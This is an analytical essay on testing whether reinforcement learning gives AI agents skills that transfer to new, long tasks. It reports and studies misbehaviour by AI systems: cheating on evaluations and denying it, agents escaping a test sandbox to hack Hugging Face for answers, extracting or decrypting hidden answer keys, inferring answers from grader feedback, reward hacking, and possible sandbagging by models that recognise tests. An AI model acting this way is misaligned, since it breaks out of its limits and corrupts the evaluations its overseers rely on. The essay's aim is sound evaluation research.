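Most capability benchmarks record only whether an agent reached the required result, so a successful cheat counts as a solved task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured the effect by auditing 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of these passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the average to 26.1% (41.5 × (1 − 0.371)). Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

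The strictest prompt telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

The same error can affect a gain from RL. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate from 20% to 40%. If the model never cheated before training but now cheats in 37% of its passes, its rate of honest passes has risen only to about 25%, and cheating accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in skill.

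The 26.1% figure leaves out the cheated passes, though, so it may underestimate what the models can do. They might have solved some of those tasks if they had been unable to cheat. Evaluators who want an upper limit have to close the loophole and run the test again.

Some cheating also requires the abilities that safety frameworks are concerned with. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Marking that run as a failure would keep the cheating from inflating the benchmark score, but it would leave out the run's strongest evidence of what the agents could and would do.

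## Measurements that would show transferable competence

To support all four premises, a test has to show a repeatable gain from RL, in settings the model could not have memorized, on tasks that resemble those that raise concern. Each study described so far meets only some of these conditions. Xi and colleagues tested agents in environments absent from training, but on short tasks. METR measures performance on long tasks, but it compares finished models that differ in much more than their RL. One experiment could combine these methods, and each part would rule out a different failure.

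| Part of the test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Whole environments that designers build after training ends | Memorized levels or answers, and skill that works only in trained environments |
| The same model before and after RL, in one fixed harness | Gains from pretraining, model size or better software around the model |
| Simplified and altered versions | Shortcuts |
| A human baseline | Faulty or impossible tasks |
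| Tasks that take a skilled person days | Gains that appear only on short, tidy problems |
| Checks for cheating | Passes that come from exploiting the grader |
| A forecast of performance on real work, made in advance | Test skill that doesn't carry over to real work |

### New environments and an old copy of the model

The developer saves one copy of the model just before RL and another when training ends. The designers start building the test environments only after both copies are saved. If they set aside existing environments instead, they have to trust that nothing from those environments reached the training data.

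*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of holding out whole environments. The team wrote 400 small environments, which are programs that each generate one type of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They set aside 50 at random, with 50 problems from each, and trained models only on environments from the other 350. But the same team designed all 400, and every problem ends with a single answer. A test for agents would need environments from several independent teams, with different commands, displays and goals, because otherwise a model could do well by learning one team's habits.

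Both copies of the model should use the same harness. The earlier copy may still fail only because it has never used such tools, and then much of the gain would be like the careful typing in the courier game. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving both copies a few examples of valid commands and by counting invalid commands separately. Another run with the best harness available would show the most the model can do.

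### Altered versions and human players

Suppose one of the new environments is a warehouse where the agent schedules deliveries. A simplified version could remove the rush orders, and an altered one could swap the meanings of two status codes and tell the agent about the swap. If the agent performed much worse without the rush orders, that would suggest it had relied on some cue they provided, as with the altered Atari games.

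People with no earlier practice should play the same versions with the same instructions. Their results show whether the tasks are possible and whether the simplified version is easier for a newcomer. Evaluators should also report scores on easy and hard tasks separately, because Chen and colleagues found that models with nearly identical averages could differ on the hardest problems.

Human baselines are expensive for long tasks. METR (2026) suggests using public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. The contest's history gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took. But a model's training data may include the winning methods, so the contest is a better test of research skill than of how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

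### Long tasks and honest passes

A large cyberattack or a campaign of sabotage would probably take a skilled person days or weeks, so the test needs tasks of similar length. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to cheat, and how evaluators count cheating can determine the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

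| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

Evaluators should rerun such tasks with the loophole closed, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. It found 11 answers that agents had reached in unintended ways. After it removed the leaked material, they still got 8 of the 11 right. (In one run, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.)

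### A forecast made before the results

Even a well-designed test only approximates real work, but evaluators can check how closely by using it to predict performance on that work. They might write down that the new model will resolve 30 to 40% of a company's software faults without help, and that the version from before RL will resolve 15 to 20%. If both predictions are wrong, the test was measuring something other than the ability to do this work. Without a written forecast, almost any result would be easy to explain away.

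OpenAI has tried this with misbehavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use. (They had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance.)

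In 13 comparable cases where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times. But over all 20 categories, the method's forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2.

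These were forecasts of behavior, not skill. Skill would be harder to forecast because real work seldom comes with a score, and users change what they ask for once a model improves. Still, the design should include a forecast, because without one nobody would have known about the simulation's 21-fold error.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose RL raises a model's average score by 40 points in its training environments and by 6 points in 20 held-out ones, where the gains have a standard deviation of 10 points. The transfer ratio is 6/40, or 0.15.

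The standard error, which is the typical error in the average, is 10/√20, or 2.24 points. With 20 environments, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors in each direction:

6 ± 2.09 × 2.24 = 6 ± 4.7

The held-out gain is therefore between about 1.3 and 10.7 points. If we treat the 40 as exact, the transfer ratio is between 0.03 and 0.27. RL probably helped in new environments on average, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

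With 80 environments and the same average and spread, the standard error falls to 1.12 points. The interval for the gain is then 3.8 to 8.2 points, and the ratio is between about 0.09 and 0.21.

Repeating the test on the same 20 environments with new seeds would help less. Suppose the true gains vary between environments with a standard deviation of 8 points, and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 6. The combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. Unlimited repeats would remove only the sampling noise, so the interval would narrow only to 2.3 to 9.7 points. Jordan and colleagues found that using more environments also made comparisons between algorithms less uncertain.

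So far, the calculation applies to one finished model. A claim about the training method also has to allow for random variation between RL runs, which could raise or lower the scores in all the held-out environments together. If the average held-out gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for a single run becomes √(2.24² + 2²), or 3.0, and the interval widens to roughly 0 to 12 points. With 80 environments it would be 1.4 to 10.6, barely narrower than the original interval from 20. Reducing the uncertainty from variation between runs requires more training runs, because adding environments doesn't affect it.

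### A transfer ratio that grows with variety

A ratio of 0.15 from one model is weak evidence about the next model, and a trend across models is more informative. If the ratio were 0.05 after training in 10 environments, 0.15 after 100 and 0.30 after 1,000, a developer could expect more general ability just from building more environments. Barnett and colleagues predicted such a trend.

There is some evidence of such a trend in small models. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and their team trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each set containing the smaller ones. All four models scored higher on the 50 held-out environments with each larger set. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gains must have come from variety and not the amount of data. This goes further than the experiment by Xi and colleagues, where a second training environment made little difference,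 but *RLVE* used puzzles and not agent tasks.

Two studies found something similar with agents that use tools:

- *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four benchmark domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after 500 environments. Web search alone went from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain.
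- *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose each time. The training combined imitation with RL, so RL may not deserve all the credit.

All of these results are held-out scores, not transfer ratios. A transfer ratio can also rise just because the gain in the training environments falls. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over more environments, the gain in each one may fall from 40 points to 20. If the held-out gain stays at 6 points, the ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.30, although the model does no better in new environments. Evaluators should therefore report both gains along with the ratio.

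### Gains on long unfamiliar tasks

A gain on long tasks in new environments should cause more concern than the same gain on short ones. Better formatting or more careful reading may be enough to raise the score on a ten-minute task. To finish a task that takes a person several days, an agent also has to notice its own mistakes, keep track of what it has tried and change its plan. It would need the same abilities to keep going if people tried to stop it.

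The average can hide this kind of gain. In the invented example, the true gains vary between environments with a standard deviation of 8 points. If they follow a bell curve, about one environment in 44 would have a gain of more than 22 points. If that environment involved breaking into a computer network, its result would matter more than the average.

### EdgeBench and learning during a task

A third worrying pattern would be faster learning within a new environment. An agent that starts badly but improves quickly may be more dangerous than one with a better first attempt, since a real target would probably differ from anything in its training. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, July 2026) measured this kind of learning.

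EdgeBench has 134 tasks in science and machine learning, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and 51 of them are public. An agent can work on each task for at least 12 hours, and the team estimates that experts would need 57.2 hours per task on average. The agent tests its work with its own tools and can submit it to a separate judge, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can keep what it learns only in its files, its notes or the record of the session.

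Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and about 38,000 hours of interaction gave the results. Scores on single tasks moved in jumps and plateaus, but the average over all the tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score reached within t hours, S_max is the curve's ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 55, a t_mid of 0.8 hours and a β of 1, the formula gives 39.3 after 2 hours and 51.6 after 12. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 and 51.3 at those times. On the same curve, another 12 hours would add less than 2 points.

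The team explains the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, where each one makes others easier to reach. If x is the share of the ceiling that the agent has reached, then:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and again at the end because little remains. The curve uses the logarithm of time, on the assumption that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. This is plausible, but the good fit doesn't confirm it, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for this one.

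The team also predicted the rest of each curve from its first 6.5 hours, with a typical error below one point. This could make long tests cheaper, though the prediction is fairly easy, since Opus 4.8 gained only about 3 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

A rising best score could also come from luck, since an agent that makes many attempts will sometimes do well. To check this, the team ran Opus 4.8 on each of 17 tasks for 12 hours in one continuous run, and for the same total time in six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent was using what it had found out earlier.

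To compare models, the team chose 18 tasks on which all the models made similar first attempts, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line through the leading models shows the gain doubling about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their best score so far, though not all newer models submitted more often.

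That is the pattern to worry about, but the trend comes from only 18 tasks, and a similar first attempt doesn't guarantee similar background knowledge. Only comparing the same model before and after RL would show whether RL made the difference.

An agent may also learn how the judge works instead of how to do the task. While building EdgeBench, the team found that an agent assigned to predict fluid flow had used the errors reported on more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. It got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best legitimate attempt scored 0.165. The team changed or removed tasks where it found such loopholes, but doesn't claim to have found them all.

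Epoch AI tests learning on a smaller scale with EBR-Bench. An agent normally plays the game Earthborne Rangers ten times, and only its best score from the last two playthroughs counts. The agent is told this in advance, so it can use the earlier playthroughs to explore.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The probability that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

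A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the consequences aren't real. It might also deliberately underperform or look for the answer key. A high score at spotting tests doesn't show that a model does any of these things, because the researchers asked it directly whether it was being tested.

The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adjusting models' awareness of being tested had effects on safety-related behavior that differed between models in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also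 mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. OpenAI acknowledges that this problem limits what its alignment tests show about GPT-6 Astra.

Comparisons of a model before and after RL are especially hard to interpret because RL can change how much the model thinks about tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compared versions of o3 from one RL run that included no alignment training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but reasoning about graders and oversight in general rose on both kinds of test. Some of the difference between the model before and after RL could therefore come from a change in how it treats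 tests.

In one of their tests, a model learned that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over the RL run. There was no such increase when the researchers said instead that scoring below that level would block deployment. These results suggest that evaluators could check for deliberate underperformance by giving both copies of a model the same tasks with different stated consequences. If the scores stay the same, such underperformance is less likely, though a model might not believe what it is told.

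More realistic tests also help. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing a test about as rarely in simulated conversations as in real ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because the simulated tools have to respond as real ones would.

### Secret training data, cost and missed dangers

Because companies keep their training environments secret, outsiders can't compute a transfer ratio for the leading models. They could still measure the held-out gain if they had access to a copy of the model from before RL, and that gain matters more than the ratio for questions of risk. Building the test environments after training ends ensures that the training data contains no exact copies of them, but it may still contain close matches. After the test, the developer could tell an auditor in confidence which test environments resembled ones used in training,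 and the auditor could report those results separately.

The amount of work required is a more serious obstacle. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues built their 400 environments by hand because leading models couldn't reliably write clear instructions, good problem generators or graders that could handle unexpected answers. Long agent tasks take even more work. If three people attempted each of 20 tasks as long as EdgeBench's average, the human baseline alone would take about 3,400 hours. An environment also stops being secret once a company's servers have received it. Evaluators could use the same environments to test several companies' models in one round, but they would need new ones for the next.

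Someone worried about catastrophe could object that this demands too much proof, since the model might have been in use for months by the time 80 environments had given a narrow interval. That is a good reason not to treat a result as safe just because it isn't yet statistically significant. Suppose the 20 environments had shown an average gain of 3 points instead of 6, with the same spread. The interval would run from −1.7 to 7.7, so the gain wouldn't be significant, but the result would still be compatible with a transfer ratio of 0.19.

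How to act on such a result depends on how bad missing a danger would be compared with a false alarm. If it would be 20 times as bad, precautions are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. In that case, a company should plan for the upper end of the interval. A small study would lead to stricter precautions than a large one with the same average, because its interval is wider. This seems reasonable, since the company can narrow the interval by testing in more environments.

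### Who could run the test now

AI companies are best placed to make these measurements because they have the model checkpoints from before RL, the training environments, the computing power, and real work on which to check a forecast. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, so someone else should build the held-out environments and withhold them until training ends. ARC Prize already does something similar with its games.

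Outside evaluators could run most of the test if companies gave them more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's private reasoning, a guide to the harness and answers to a questionnaire. It doesn't list a copy of the model from before RL or any training environments. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

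Academic researchers could run nearly the whole design today on open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked how test recognition changed across the published training stages of Olmo 3, from the base model to the final reasoning model. Researchers could use the same checkpoints to compare skill before and after RL. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes forecasting behavior in real use from public collections of conversations instead of a company's private ones. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were weaker than those from private data but still informative.
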